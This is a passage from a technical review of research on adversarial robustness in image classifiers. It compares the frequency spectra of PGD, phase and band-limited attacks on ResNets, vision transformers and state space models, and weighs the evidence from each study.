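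They demonstrated this on artificial data with two useful directions, one in which a small shift ε separated the classes and another in which the classes alternated in stripes. The network relied almost entirely on the stripes when ε was below 0.2 and used only the shift when ε was above 0.5. Every network classified the test data perfectly. That CIFAR-10 networks behave this way for the same reason is a conjecture. The timing of learning may also contribute. Caro and colleagues found that attacks on a normally trained ResNet-18 start at low frequencies and reach high ones later in training, so adversarial training may prevent the network from ever learning to use fine detail.

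Huang and colleagues compared three ResNet-18 networks on each dataset to separate the influence of the data from that of the model. They trained one on ordinary images, one on low-pass images, and one with PGD adversarial training. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The low-pass filters keep a central square of Fourier coefficients, up to about 4 or 8 cycles per image in each direction.

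| Training images | Unfiltered test images | Test images up to 4 cycles | Test images up to 8 cycles | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 17.9 | 46.7 | 0.0 |
| Low-pass | 92.0 | 45.3 | 91.5 | 0.05 |
| Attacked with PGD | 82.0 | 57.8 | 78.6 | 51.7 |

Huang and colleagues averaged the PGD spectra over 2,000 test images per network. The spectra differed between datasets under the same kind of training, and between the three kinds of training on the same dataset. Perturbations against the low-pass network lay mostly inside the band it had trained on, and those against the adversarially trained network lay at low frequencies. They conclude that the spectrum depends on both the data and the model. In their experiments, "model" means the trained weights, since the architecture was always a ResNet-18. The table also shows that a low-frequency network need not be robust, because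 the low-pass network had almost no accuracy left under PGD.

They then proposed a regulariser, spectral alignment, to add to adversarial training:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\mathcal{F}(f(x_i))-\mathcal{F}(f(x_i+\delta_i))\big\|_1$$

In the better of the two versions, a second copy of the network, whose weights are averages over earlier epochs, processes the clean image. On a ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.2% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10, from 23.8% to 26.1% on CIFAR-100, and from 18.3% to 19.6% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by about half a point at most. The average gain was 3.1 points under 20-step PGD and 1.9 under AutoAttack.

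These gains are weak evidence about image frequencies, because the Fourier transform in the regulariser applies to the network's outputs, not to the image. Since the transform is linear, the penalty measures how much an attack changes the outputs, and with an ℓ2 norm the transform would change the penalty only by a constant factor. The ablations vary the distance function and λ, but none removes the transform, so the improvement may come from matching the outputs for clean and attacked images.

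The frequencies that adversarial training needs to cover also depend on the dataset. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on perturbations that mixed low-frequency and high-frequency parts in different proportions. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, more weight on the low-frequency part raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, until robustness on ImageNet dropped steeply at a weight of 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then collapsed as this weight increased, because the network had trained too little against high frequencies. Bernhard and colleagues found a similar dependence when they added their penalties to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a high-pass penalty gave no robustness by itself, but with adversarial training it raised accuracy under PGD from 55% to 60% without reducing clean accuracy.

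Other training objectives can also shift the spectrum on the same dataset. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trained a linear classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations against this classifier had less high-frequency content than those against a standard classifier and resembled those against an adversarially trained one. The linear classifier resisted small perturbations better than a standard one, but still needed adversarial training to be competitive. Shao and colleagues changed the objective by guiding their networks with signals from human brain recordings.

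### Representation cost theory

The experiments show that the data affect the band, but not how. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) offers a mathematical explanation. The representation cost of a function is the smallest sum of squared weights that lets a given network compute it. Weight decay, a standard part of training, penalises squared weights, so it favours functions with a low representation cost.

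Godfrey and colleagues derive this penalty for linear convolutional networks with full-width filters. With one channel and one output, training L layers with weight decay λ is equivalent to training a single linear predictor β with λ times the sparsity penalty that Gunasekar and colleagues found in the implicit bias of gradient descent. Godfrey and colleagues' result comes from explicit weight decay, and it holds for any loss and for several channels and outputs. With several channels and outputs, each frequency has a matrix instead of a single coefficient, and the penalty applies to the matrix's singular values.

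The penalty treats all frequencies alike, so any preference must come from the data. With L = 1 and a squared-error loss, the solution is ridge regression. If different frequencies vary independently across the training images, which is roughly true of CIFAR-10, then

$$\hat\beta[d]\approx\frac{\tau_d}{\tau_d+\lambda}\,\hat\beta_{\text{LS}}[d]$$

Here β̂[d] is the predictor's Fourier coefficient at frequency d, τ_d is the variance of the training images at that frequency, and β̂_LS is the solution without weight decay. If τ is 1 at a low frequency and 0.01 at a high one, then with λ = 0.1 the network keeps 91% of the low coefficient and 9% of the high one. With λ = 1, it keeps 50% and 1%. The input gradient of a linear network is proportional to β, so the network's sensitivity should follow the spectrum of the images, which in photographs falls steadily with frequency.

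Godfrey and colleagues predict from this that a network's sensitivity follows the frequency content of its training images, and that it does so more closely in deeper networks and in networks trained with more weight decay. They tested these predictions on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and on high-pass versions of both with the lowest frequencies removed. They measured sensitivity as the size of the network's gradient at each frequency, averaged over validation images and five training runs.

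| Prediction | Networks that agreed | Networks that didn't, or gave unclear results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity follows the training images | Full-width networks with ReLU, a small fast CNN, VGG; ResNet in part | AlexNet with a contrastive objective |
| Greater depth strengthens the effect | Full-width networks with ReLU | VGG on ordinary images, ResNet |
| More weight decay strengthens the effect | Full-width networks with ReLU, a small fast CNN | ResNet |

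The theory's predictions are most accurate for the networks that come closest to its assumptions. In ResNets, more weight decay seemed to raise sensitivity at high frequencies instead of lowering it. The AlexNets were trained with a contrastive objective, which teaches a network to spread its features evenly instead of predicting labels. Their training images had most of their power at low frequencies, yet the networks were more sensitive at higher frequencies. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that the network has to amplify weak frequencies to spread its features out.

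Networks trained on high-pass images also remained sensitive to the lowest frequencies, which those images didn't contain. In many cases this sensitivity grew during training, so it wasn't simply left over from the random initial weights. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that it comes from the nonlinearities, small filters and pooling, which their theory leaves out. They ran no attacks, but a small ℓ2 adversarial perturbation has the gradient's spectrum, so their curves should still describe weak attacks.

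The ridge formula also hides the role of the labels. The unpenalised solution β̂_LS[d] equals c_d/τ_d, where c_d is the covariance between frequency d and the label, and substituting this gives

$$\hat\beta[d]\approx\frac{c_d}{\tau_d+\lambda}$$

A weak frequency can therefore get a large weight if it helps to predict the label and λ is small. If every frequency had the same correlation with the label, the sensitivity would peak where τ_d equals λ rather than at the strongest frequency. This could explain why CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks differ even though both datasets have most of their variance at low frequencies. Fine detail would reveal more about the class in one dataset than in the other.

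### What the two views still dispute

Results for normally trained CIFAR-10 networks conflict. Maiya and colleagues found the strongest response at high frequencies. Bernhard and colleagues found perturbations spread fairly evenly over the spectrum, and the margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured were nearly even too. Godfrey and colleagues found that sensitivity in their VGG networks generally fell as frequency rose. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the measurements. Maiya and colleagues took gradients at attacked images and displayed them with histogram equalisation, which can make small differences look large, while Godfrey and colleagues used clean images. The studies also used different networks and training settings, and under the theory, weight decay alone can move the peak.

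There is also evidence that the design matters when the data stay the same. Chen and colleagues tested convolutional networks and transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On all three datasets, attacks worked through middle and high frequencies in the convolutional networks and through low and middle frequencies in the transformers. The convolutional result seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that attacks on a Tiny ImageNet ResNet-18 did most of their damage at low frequencies. The filtering method may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues filtered the whole attacked image, and removing half the bandwidth cuts a normal ResNet-18's accuracy on clean Tiny ImageNet pictures from 60% to 18%. A low-frequency perturbation can't lower accuracy much further when the network already misclassifies most of the blurred images. The contrast between convolutional networks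 and transformers is harder to explain this way, because Chen and colleagues filtered the images the same way for both.

The effect of architecture also depends on the data, since the kernel-size effect that Caro and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A plausible compromise is that the images and labels determine which frequencies are useful, and the design determines how easily a network can learn to use each of them. The remaining disagreement is about how large each effect is, and existing experiments can't settle it. Most of the studies that varied the data used only convolutional networks, and Bernhard and colleagues changed the network along with the dataset. Chen and colleagues varied both the design and the data, but they filtered whole images, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the perturbation from that of the blurring. A decisive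 experiment would train the same designs, including transformers and networks with large filters, on several datasets with equal image sizes and numbers of classes. It would also fix the weight decay and training time, and compare the unfiltered PGD spectra.

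## The view that frequency explains why vision transformers resist attack better than convolutional networks

Researchers blame the high-frequency perturbations against convolutional networks on small sliding filters and a grid that shrinks from layer to layer. The plain vision transformer has neither feature, and Caro and colleagues found lower-frequency perturbations against small ViTs than against a ResNet-18. In 2021 several groups argued that transformers are also harder to attack, and that this is because they use lower frequencies.

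The argument begins with fine patterns in photographs that correlate with certain labels, though people barely notice them. A convolutional network learns to use these patterns because they raise its accuracy, but they are so faint that a small perturbation can overwrite them. If a fine texture changes pixel values by 2/255 and a coarse outline changes them by 40/255, an attack with a budget of 4/255 can reverse the texture but hardly affects the outline. A network that relies on outlines should therefore lose less accuracy at the same budget.

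The argument depends on the difference in strength because the effect of a small attack depends on the length of the input gradient, not its spectrum. To separate two classes with a margin of 1 using a single pattern of amplitude a, a linear classifier needs a weight of 1/a, so a fainter pattern means a longer gradient. This reasoning doesn't involve attention, so it should hold for any network that ignores fine detail. However, the low-pass ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained had almost no accuracy left under PGD.

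### Filtered attacks on ViTs and convolutional networks

Shao and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. They attacked publicly available ImageNet models with 40 steps of ℓ∞ PGD on 1,000 images. For ordinary PGD, they used budgets from 0.001 to 0.01 on pixels scaled between 0 and 1. These equal 0.26/255 to 2.6/255, all below the usual 4/255. At 0.001, ViT-S/16 (a small ViT with 16-pixel patches) kept 55.4% accuracy and a ResNet-50 kept 28.2%. At 0.01, no model kept more than 4%. The gap was widest at 0.001, but saving the image in an ordinary file would erase a change that small, because rounding each colour value to a whole number removes anything smaller than 0.5/255.

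To find out which frequencies reduced accuracy, they filtered the finished perturbations. The low-frequency part contained the lowest 32 of the 224 DCT indices in each direction, and the high-frequency part contained the highest 192. The table shows accuracy in percent at a budget of 0.003.

| Network | Clean images | Low-frequency part only | High-frequency part only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
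| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 64.3 | 53.1 | 14.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 64.1 | 62.3 | 23.4 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 64.7 | 32.5 | 10.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 79.0 | 24.4 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 17.1 | 3.2 |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet front end | 84.0 | 81.4 | 29.2 | 8.4 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1 | 77.2 | 20.5 | 7.0 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 31.1 | 12.3 |

The high-frequency part alone reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy to 17.1% and ViT-B/16's only to 53.1%, as the frequency view predicts. But ViT-B/16 lost more accuracy to the high-frequency part (22.6 points) than to the low-frequency part (11.4 points), so the table doesn't show that attacks on transformers work mainly through low frequencies. One mask has 2% of the coefficients and the other has 73%. Because these are filtered attacks, each part also has only the energy that PGD put there.

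Neither part accounts for most of the damage to ViT-B/16, which lost 61.1 points to the whole perturbation. Splitting a perturbation can leave both parts too weak to change the label, a problem that an attack optimised inside each band would have avoided. The two masks also omit about a quarter of the coefficients, those for patterns that are coarse in one direction and fine in the other, such as vertical stripes.

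The networks rank differently under a stronger attack. With AutoAttack at 0.001, ViT-S/16 kept 48.1%, but ConvNeXt-S fell to 15.9% from 42.4% under PGD, and Swin-S fell to 7.9% from 40.0%. The ResNet-50 kept 13.2%. Swin is also a transformer, so the advantage in these tests is specific to the plain ViT design and doesn't extend to attention in general.

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that ViTs only look robust because their gradients mislead the attack. It tests the models with the Boundary Attack, which uses only a model's final decisions and shrinks a successful perturbation step by step. On 100 images, the final perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of 3.98 for ViT-B/16 and 1.74 for a ResNet-50.

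Shao and colleagues also measured certified robustness, a guarantee (with high probability) that no perturbation within a given ℓ2 radius changes the answer. The method adds random noise to many copies of the image, cleans each copy with a denoising network, and takes the classifier's most common answer. At a radius of 0.1, it certified correct answers on 59.4% of images for ViT-S/16 and 45.8% for a ResNet-50, and the gap was almost the same at 0.5 (39.7% against 26.8%). This suggests that the ViT is better at classifying denoised images, because the gap should grow with the radius if the ViT tolerated larger perturbations. Shao and colleagues also say that the denoiser was harder to train for the ResNet.

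### Adding convolutional blocks to a ViT

The most interesting experiment for the frequency view changes the front of the transformer. One hybrid feeds ViT-B/16 with the feature maps of a ResNet instead of raw patches. Another, T2T-ViT, merges neighbouring tokens in several steps before the main transformer blocks, which helps it to learn edges and lines. (Tokens are the vectors that a transformer makes from patches.)

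In the first hybrid, clean accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.0%. At a budget of 0.001, robust accuracy fell from 48.9% to 45.5% under PGD and from 39.8% to 27.7% under AutoAttack. The filtered attacks in the table also show that the ResNet front end made the network much more sensitive to the high-frequency part of the perturbation and less sensitive to the low-frequency part. Both versions have the same transformer and pretraining data, so the comparison is fairly well controlled.

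T2T-ViT-14 did much worse, scoring 12.9% under AutoAttack, while the larger T2T-ViT-24, with ten more transformer blocks, reached 20.8%. Shao and colleagues report that T2T-ViT-14 scored 35.2 points lower than ViT-S/16. That comparison is less controlled because ViT-S/16 has more than twice as many parameters and was pretrained on 14 million images, while T2T-ViT-14 had no pretraining. Among pure ViTs, the larger ViT-B/16 was less robust than ViT-S/16.

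They also plotted the features in each network's first block. Edges and lines were obvious in the ResNets and hard to see in ViT-B/16, which fits the argument. But they enlarged the ViT's input to 1,792 pixels to get feature maps of equal size, so each patch covered only about two original pixels in each direction. Patches that smooth contain little edge structure, and the ViT had never trained on such inputs.

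Training alone can change robustness by more than the ResNet front end did. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose close neighbours also give a low loss. A ViT-B/16 trained from scratch with this method kept 59.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, 20 points more than the ordinary ViT-B/16. In their introduction, Shao and colleagues compare 59.8% for ViTs with at most 16.7% for convolutional networks, but the first figure comes from this specially trained ViT and the second from conventionally trained networks. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, wrongly credit the 59.8% to adversarial training.

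### Which frequencies the networks need in clean images

Benz and colleagues filtered ordinary images before classification. As they removed more high frequencies, the ResNets lost accuracy faster than the ViTs. A ResNet-50 with extensive pretraining was more accurate than ViT-L/16 on mildly blurred images but less accurate on strongly blurred ones. When they removed low frequencies instead, the ViTs lost accuracy fastest.

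This is good evidence that these ViTs rely more on coarse structure, but weaker evidence about attacks, because the frequencies a network relies on are not always the ones an attack changes. MLP-Mixer gives some support for a link between frequency and robustness, since it responded to filtering more like a ResNet than a ViT and its robustness was between the two. It has no sliding filters and its layers mix information across the whole image, so global mixing doesn't by itself make a network rely on low frequencies.

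In their PGD results, the ViT appears weaker than the ResNet at the tiny budget of 0.1/255, a reversal of the usual ranking. The attack success rate was 44.9% for a ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet and 35.8% for a ResNet-50. But these rates include images the models misclassified before the attack, which were 20.8% for the ViT and 7.0% for the ResNet. Subtracting them leaves 24.1 points for the ViT and 28.8 for the ResNet, so the reversal disappears.

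Benz and colleagues also suggest that convolutional networks are easier to attack because a sliding filter recognises a pattern anywhere in the image, so the attacker can use every position. This explanation does not depend on high or low frequencies. They trained three small networks to tell apart two images, one with a vertical black stripe in the centre and one with a horizontal stripe. The perturbation against the fully connected network was a single stripe in the centre, while the one against the convolutional network was a set of stripes across the whole image. The smallest perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack found had an ℓ2 norm of 12.6 for the convolutional network, 25.1 for the fully connected one and 27.8 for the ViT. Repeated stripes are close to a single wave, which agrees with the work of Tsuzuku and Sato. The experiment used only two training images, and Benz and colleagues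 themselves call the link vague.

Perturbations also transferred better from ViTs to convolutional networks than in the other direction. With a budget of 16/255, perturbations computed on ViT-B/16 fooled a ResNet-50 on 31.7% of images, while those computed on the ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 on 17.7%. Shao and colleagues, who saw a similar asymmetry, think that networks share coarse patterns, while fine ones are specific to one network. The same asymmetry would appear if ViT-B/16 were just harder to fool.

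### Phase attacks

If transformers depend on coarse structure, an attack on coarse structure should hurt them. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, tested this with an attack on the image's Fourier coefficients. Each coefficient has a magnitude M, the strength of a wave, and a phase φ, its position. Leaving out the clipping, the attacked image is

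$$x'=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M\,\delta_{\text{mag}}\;e^{i(\phi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\big)+\delta_{\text{pixel}}$$

Each attack changes one of the three δ terms and leaves the others neutral. The optimiser raises the classification loss while keeping the ℓ2 difference from the original image small, and a weight λ balances the two goals.

Shifting the phase of a wave of magnitude M by an angle θ changes its coefficient by 2M|sin(θ/2)|. The same shift therefore changes the strong, coarse waves in a photograph much more than the faint, fine ones. A phase attack tends towards low frequencies for this reason, whatever network it targets, and it can never change a fine pattern by more than twice its original strength.

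Kim and colleagues measured the size of each attack by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher for smaller changes. It is 30 dB if every pixel value changes by 8/255 and 48 dB if every value changes by 1/255. The pixel attack was the strongest against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and the phase attack was the strongest against the ViTs and Swin-B. When attacks succeeded on most images, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to the pixel attack, but less robust to the phase and magnitude attacks. Above 45 to 50 dB, where few attacks succeeded, this order no longer held, and some of the transformers became about as robust as the ResNets to phase attacks.

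The distortions differed as the frequency view predicts. The phase attack concentrated its changes at high frequencies against ResNet-50, despite the attack's built-in tendency, and at low frequencies against the other models. Kim and colleagues then allowed it to change only the highest of ten frequency regions. This was the weakest version of the attack against ViT-B, but against ResNet-50 it worked better than changing all frequencies. The unrestricted attack could have found the same perturbation, but its optimiser evidently missed it, so small differences between these attacks are weak evidence about the networks.

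An attacker would choose whichever method works best on the target, so a fair test of overall robustness would compare the ResNets under the pixel attack with the ViTs under the phase attack at equal PSNR. Kim and colleagues compared the networks only under the same kind of attack. They found that the ranking depends on the attack, which is enough to refute a general claim that transformers are more robust.

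In one experiment on the role of phase, the networks classified images that combined the magnitudes of one picture with the phases of another. ViT-B gave the class of the phase image in 33.9% of cases and the class of the magnitude image in 0.3%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 2.0% and 0.1%, and almost all its answers matched neither image. Phases carry the positions of edges and outlines, so this fits the idea that the ViT uses shape. In another test, ViT-B kept 85.6% accuracy after all magnitudes were reduced by 90%. But scaling every magnitude by the same factor only darkens the picture, so that test is about brightness, not phase.

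DeiT-S was an exception among the transformers because the pixel attack worked well against it, as it did against the ResNets. It learned partly by imitating a convolutional network, a procedure called distillation. A DeiT-S trained without distillation was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like the ViTs. The two versions had the same design, so training can change which frequencies a transformer is most vulnerable to.

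### Adversarially trained networks

Chen and colleagues reported a similar division in 2025 with ordinary attacks. When they kept only the lowest frequencies of clean and attacked images, the convolutional networks had nearly the same accuracy on both, while ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on the attacked images. Part of this contrast could be a floor effect. If transformers recognise blurred images better, as Benz and colleagues found, they have more accuracy to lose on these images.

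Chen and colleagues also tested adversarially trained networks, but only a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet. The middle and high frequencies of the attacked images caused the errors in the ordinary ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies caused them in the adversarially trained one. The perturbations against the adversarially trained network also had more coarse structure and less fine structure. It was therefore vulnerable in the same frequency range as an ordinary transformer.

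However, the transformers fell to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, while the adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Huang and colleagues kept 51.7% under PGD on the same dataset. A model with a weak band at low frequencies can therefore be substantially robust or not robust at all, at least at this budget.

### Band-limited attacks on state space models and their rivals

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024), by Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, comes closest to testing the frequency view directly, because it confines PGD to a frequency band instead of filtering a finished perturbation. It tests 16 ImageNet models. The table gives the percent accuracy of the largest version of each design, along with a ResNet-50 and the smallest ViT. Most of the images must have been easy to classify, since the ResNet-50 still got 95% right under the weakest low-frequency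 attack.

| Network | Low band, 16/255 | High band, 2/255 | High band, 8/255 | All frequencies, 1/255 | All frequencies, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 77.3 | 61.8 | 26.2 | 30.9 | 1.3 |
| Swin-B | 93.3 | 40.5 | 9.3 | 30.1 | 9.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 91.7 | 39.3 | 8.8 | 31.0 | 6.2 |
| VMamba-B | 92.2 | 45.4 | 10.4 | 33.1 | 9.9 |
| MambaVision-B | 93.2 | 45.7 | 18.4 | 28.8 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.9 | 43.6 | 16.4 | 29.7 | 2.0 |
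| ViT-T | 46.3 | 38.5 | 5.5 | 11.1 | 0.2 |

ViT-B was the most robust network against high-frequency attacks and the least robust of the first six against low-frequency ones. Both results support the claim that ViTs rely on lower frequencies. But ViT-B had no advantage when PGD could use all frequencies. At 1/255, the first six networks were within 4.3 points of each other, and at 2/255 ViT-B was the least robust of them. This is the strongest evidence here against frequency as an explanation of robustness.

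The ViT design doesn't guarantee resistance to high-frequency perturbations either. ViT-T was less robust than the ResNet-50 at every high-frequency budget in the study. ViT-B is larger than ViT-T, and Malik and colleagues note that ViT-B, unlike the other models, was pretrained on a larger dataset.

The low-band figures probably overstate robustness. For the ResNet-50 and all three MambaVision models, accuracy rose slightly when the budget grew from 12/255 to 16/255. A well-optimised attack can't get weaker with a larger budget, because the smaller perturbations are still allowed. However, the gap between ViT-B and the other models is about 10 points or more, far larger than these rises.

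Malik and colleagues conclude that state space models are more robust than ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin under ordinary attacks. This is true of VMamba, which led in every size class at 1/255 and 2/255, though by very little among the largest models. MambaVision, which combines state space layers with attention, did worse than ConvNeXt in all three sizes at 1/255.

*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, by Du, Li and Xu (2024), found a larger advantage for VMamba than the other study did. Under five steps of PGD at 1/255, VMamba-B kept 33.8% accuracy and Swin-B 21.6%, a gap of 12.2 points compared with 3.0. The two studies used different image sets, and five steps of PGD is a weak attack. Du and colleagues also found that attacks have trouble estimating the gradient through one of VMamba's internal parameters, so gradient masking is possible. AutoAttack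 would be a useful check, given how far it lowered the accuracy of Swin and ConvNeXt in tests by Shao and colleagues.

### Comparisons under matched training

Most of these comparisons use already trained models from public collections, and the models differ in much more than design. In Shao and colleagues' study, the ViT-B/16 had 87 million parameters and was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images, while the ResNet-50 had 25 million parameters and was trained only on ImageNet. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that with public models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors".

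Pretraining seems to explain only part of the gap. Shao and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images. At a budget of 0.001, its accuracy under PGD was 24.7%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Benz and colleagues found that at a budget of 0.3/255, PGD succeeded on 63.6% of images against a pretrained ViT-B/16, 68.3% against a version trained on ImageNet alone, and 86.3% against a ResNet-50. Kim and colleagues found that training on a larger dataset helped ViT-B against strong attacks, but the benefit disappeared when the perturbations were small.

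The training recipe matters more. Transformers usually train with heavy data augmentation (random changes to the training images), strong weight decay and the AdamW optimiser, while the classic ResNet recipe is lighter. In 2021 Bai and colleagues trained a DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 of similar size with the same recipe. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), the ResNet's robustness to PGD and AutoAttack was then indistinguishable from the transformer's. Mondal and Jagtap say the result shows that convolutional networks can match or even outperform ViTs under strong attacks. The transformers kept their advantage on unusual images, such as corrupted or stylised photographs, and ablations traced it to self-attention.

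*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites Bai and colleagues and a 2022 study by Mo and colleagues, in which ViTs with standard training did not necessarily do better than convolutional networks under attack. It also cites Dingeto and Kim (2024), whose regularisation method made ViTs more robust than convolutional networks. The advantage of ViTs can thus depend on how the networks are trained.

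Shao and colleagues knew of the comparison by Bai and colleagues but chose to compare models that their designers had tuned separately, arguing that this is fairer because a single training recipe may suit one design better than another. Their approach is reasonable for choosing a finished model, but testing whether the design itself causes robustness requires keeping the recipe fixed or, better, trying several recipes on every design. ViTs are also more delicate in adversarial training and need a gradual warm-up of the augmentation to avoid collapse, so a recipe that suits ResNets could easily understate their robustness.

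A weaker form of the frequency view could still be true despite the matched comparisons. The transformer recipe may have made the ResNet more robust by shifting its reliance towards lower frequencies. Frequency would then still be the cause of the robustness, but training would determine which frequencies the network relies on. The theory of Godfrey and colleagues predicts such a shift from stronger weight decay, although their own ResNets did not follow the prediction. Alternatively, the ResNet may have become equally robust while keeping its high-frequency weakness. These studies mostly compare accuracies, and distinguishing the two possibilities would require the perturbation spectra of the matched networks.

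## Whether a narrow perturbation spectrum makes a network easier to attack

A related argument attributes a network's weakness to the width of its preferred frequency band rather than the band's position. Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, reported that perturbations against two convolutional networks were concentrated at low frequencies, while those against a ViT covered nearly the whole spectrum. They concluded that an attack on the ViT has to change almost every frequency, and gave this as one reason ViTs are more robust.

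The usual budgets limit the size of a perturbation but not the number of frequencies in it, so changing more frequencies isn't necessarily harder for an attacker. A narrow perturbation spectrum therefore doesn't by itself show that a network is easier to attack.

### What Paul and Chen measured

Paul and Chen used 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set and tested a ResNet-50, a ViT-B/16 and a BiT-m r50x3. BiT (Big Transfer) is a family of enlarged ResNets pretrained, like the ViT, on ImageNet-21K. They generated the perturbations with DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear near the image, moves the image to the nearest decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes. They then took the DCT of each perturbation and mapped its energy by frequency.

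Let m be the margin, the gap between the network's output for the correct class and its output for the closest rival, and let w be the gradient of m with respect to the pixels. One DeepFool step under the ℓ2 norm is

$$\delta=-\frac{m}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\frac{m}{\|w\|_2}$$

The spectrum of the step depends only on w. The length of the step measures how hard the image is to attack, but Paul and Chen base their argument on the spectrum.

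They used PGD only to measure how fast the loss grows. On 100 images that both networks classified correctly, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.26/255, the loss of a ViT-L/16 rose much more slowly than that of a BiT-m r101x3. To first order, a slower rise means a smaller gradient, whatever its spectrum. The two experiments also used different versions of ViT and BiT, so no network has both a published spectrum and a loss curve. The PGD perturbations shown in the appendix were generally smoother for the ViT. Smooth perturbations have little high-frequency energy, which seems inconsistent with the claim that attacks on ViTs need the whole spectrum.

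Another of Paul and Chen's experiments also counts against spectrum width as the explanation. They added single Fourier waves to 1,000 images and recorded the error rate at each frequency. The median error rate was 40.4% for a ResNet-50, 16.4% for BiT-m r101x3 and 7.6% for ViT-L/16. Both convolutional families had narrow DeepFool spectra, yet BiT's error rate was much closer to the ViT's than to the ResNet-50's. They suggest that BiT was less sensitive because it was a wider network and was pretrained on more data.

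### Why the spectra of ResNet-50 disagree

In 2022, Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their phase attack distorted mostly high frequencies against a ResNet-50 and mostly low frequencies against a ViT. Shao and colleagues' filtered attacks also hurt a ResNet-50 mainly through high frequencies, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the smallest margins on ImageNet at low frequencies.

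The choice of attack probably doesn't explain the disagreement about ResNet-50. Neither ℓ2 DeepFool nor the phase attack takes the sign of the gradient, so the sign step can't be the cause. The phase attack is also inherently biased towards low frequencies, so it should have made the ResNet-50 perturbations look coarser than they were.

How the spectrum is plotted could matter more. Like an averaged spectrum, a two-dimensional DCT map hides how many more fine patterns there are than coarse ones. Suppose that each coefficient in the lowest 32 of 224 indices in both directions holds 20 times as much energy as any other coefficient. The map would show a bright corner, and a reader would call the perturbation low-frequency. Adding up the energy in each band would show that the corner contains only 29% of the total.

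The ViT's broad spectrum may come partly from its patches. A ViT-B/16 reads the image in steps of 16 pixels, so its gradient can contain patterns that repeat every 16 pixels. These patterns have frequencies of 14, 28, 42 cycles per image and so on, and would appear as spots all over the map even if most of the energy were at low frequencies. Training could also contribute, since two networks called ResNet-50 can have quite different weights. Finding the cause would require running both attacks on the same weights and reporting the energy per coefficient and the total in each band.

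### A first-order calculation

Suppose that the spectra are as Paul and Chen describe them. Whether the narrow ones make a network easier to attack has an approximate answer, which assumes that the loss is linear across the whole budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, the best attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient g. The dual of the ℓ2 norm is the ℓ2 norm itself, and the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values:

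$$\Delta L_{\ell_2}\approx\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2,\qquad \Delta L_{\ell_\infty}\approx\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1=\varepsilon\,c\,\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2$$

Here n is the number of pixel values, and c is the cosine from the formula of Cheng and colleagues, with zero entries counted. c is larger when the gradient's size is spread more evenly over the pixels. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the corresponding one-step attacks, which follow the normalised gradient or its sign, are optimal up to an error of order ε².

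The derivation of the small PGD step showed that the width of the spectrum makes no difference under an ℓ2 budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it can make a difference through c.

| Gradient | Spectrum | c |
|---|---|---|
| Single sine wave | Narrow | 0.90 |
| Horizontal sine wave times a vertical one | Narrow | 0.81 |
| Noise with normally distributed entries | Broad | 0.80 |
| Noise with Laplace-distributed entries | Broad | 0.71 |
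| Entries of equal size with random signs | Broad | 1.00 |
| Single sine wave in one quarter of the image, zero elsewhere | Narrow | 0.45 |

For gradients of equal length, the loss rises about 13% more when the gradient is a single sine wave than when it is normally distributed noise. An attack with a budget of 4/255 on a network with the sine-wave gradient would do as much damage as one with 4.5/255 on a network with the noise gradient. Even this small effect isn't reliable, as the last two rows show. A gradient with a broad spectrum can have the highest possible c, and one with a narrow spectrum can have a low c if it covers only part of the image. The effect depends on how evenly the gradient is spread across the pixels, which its spectrum doesn't determine.

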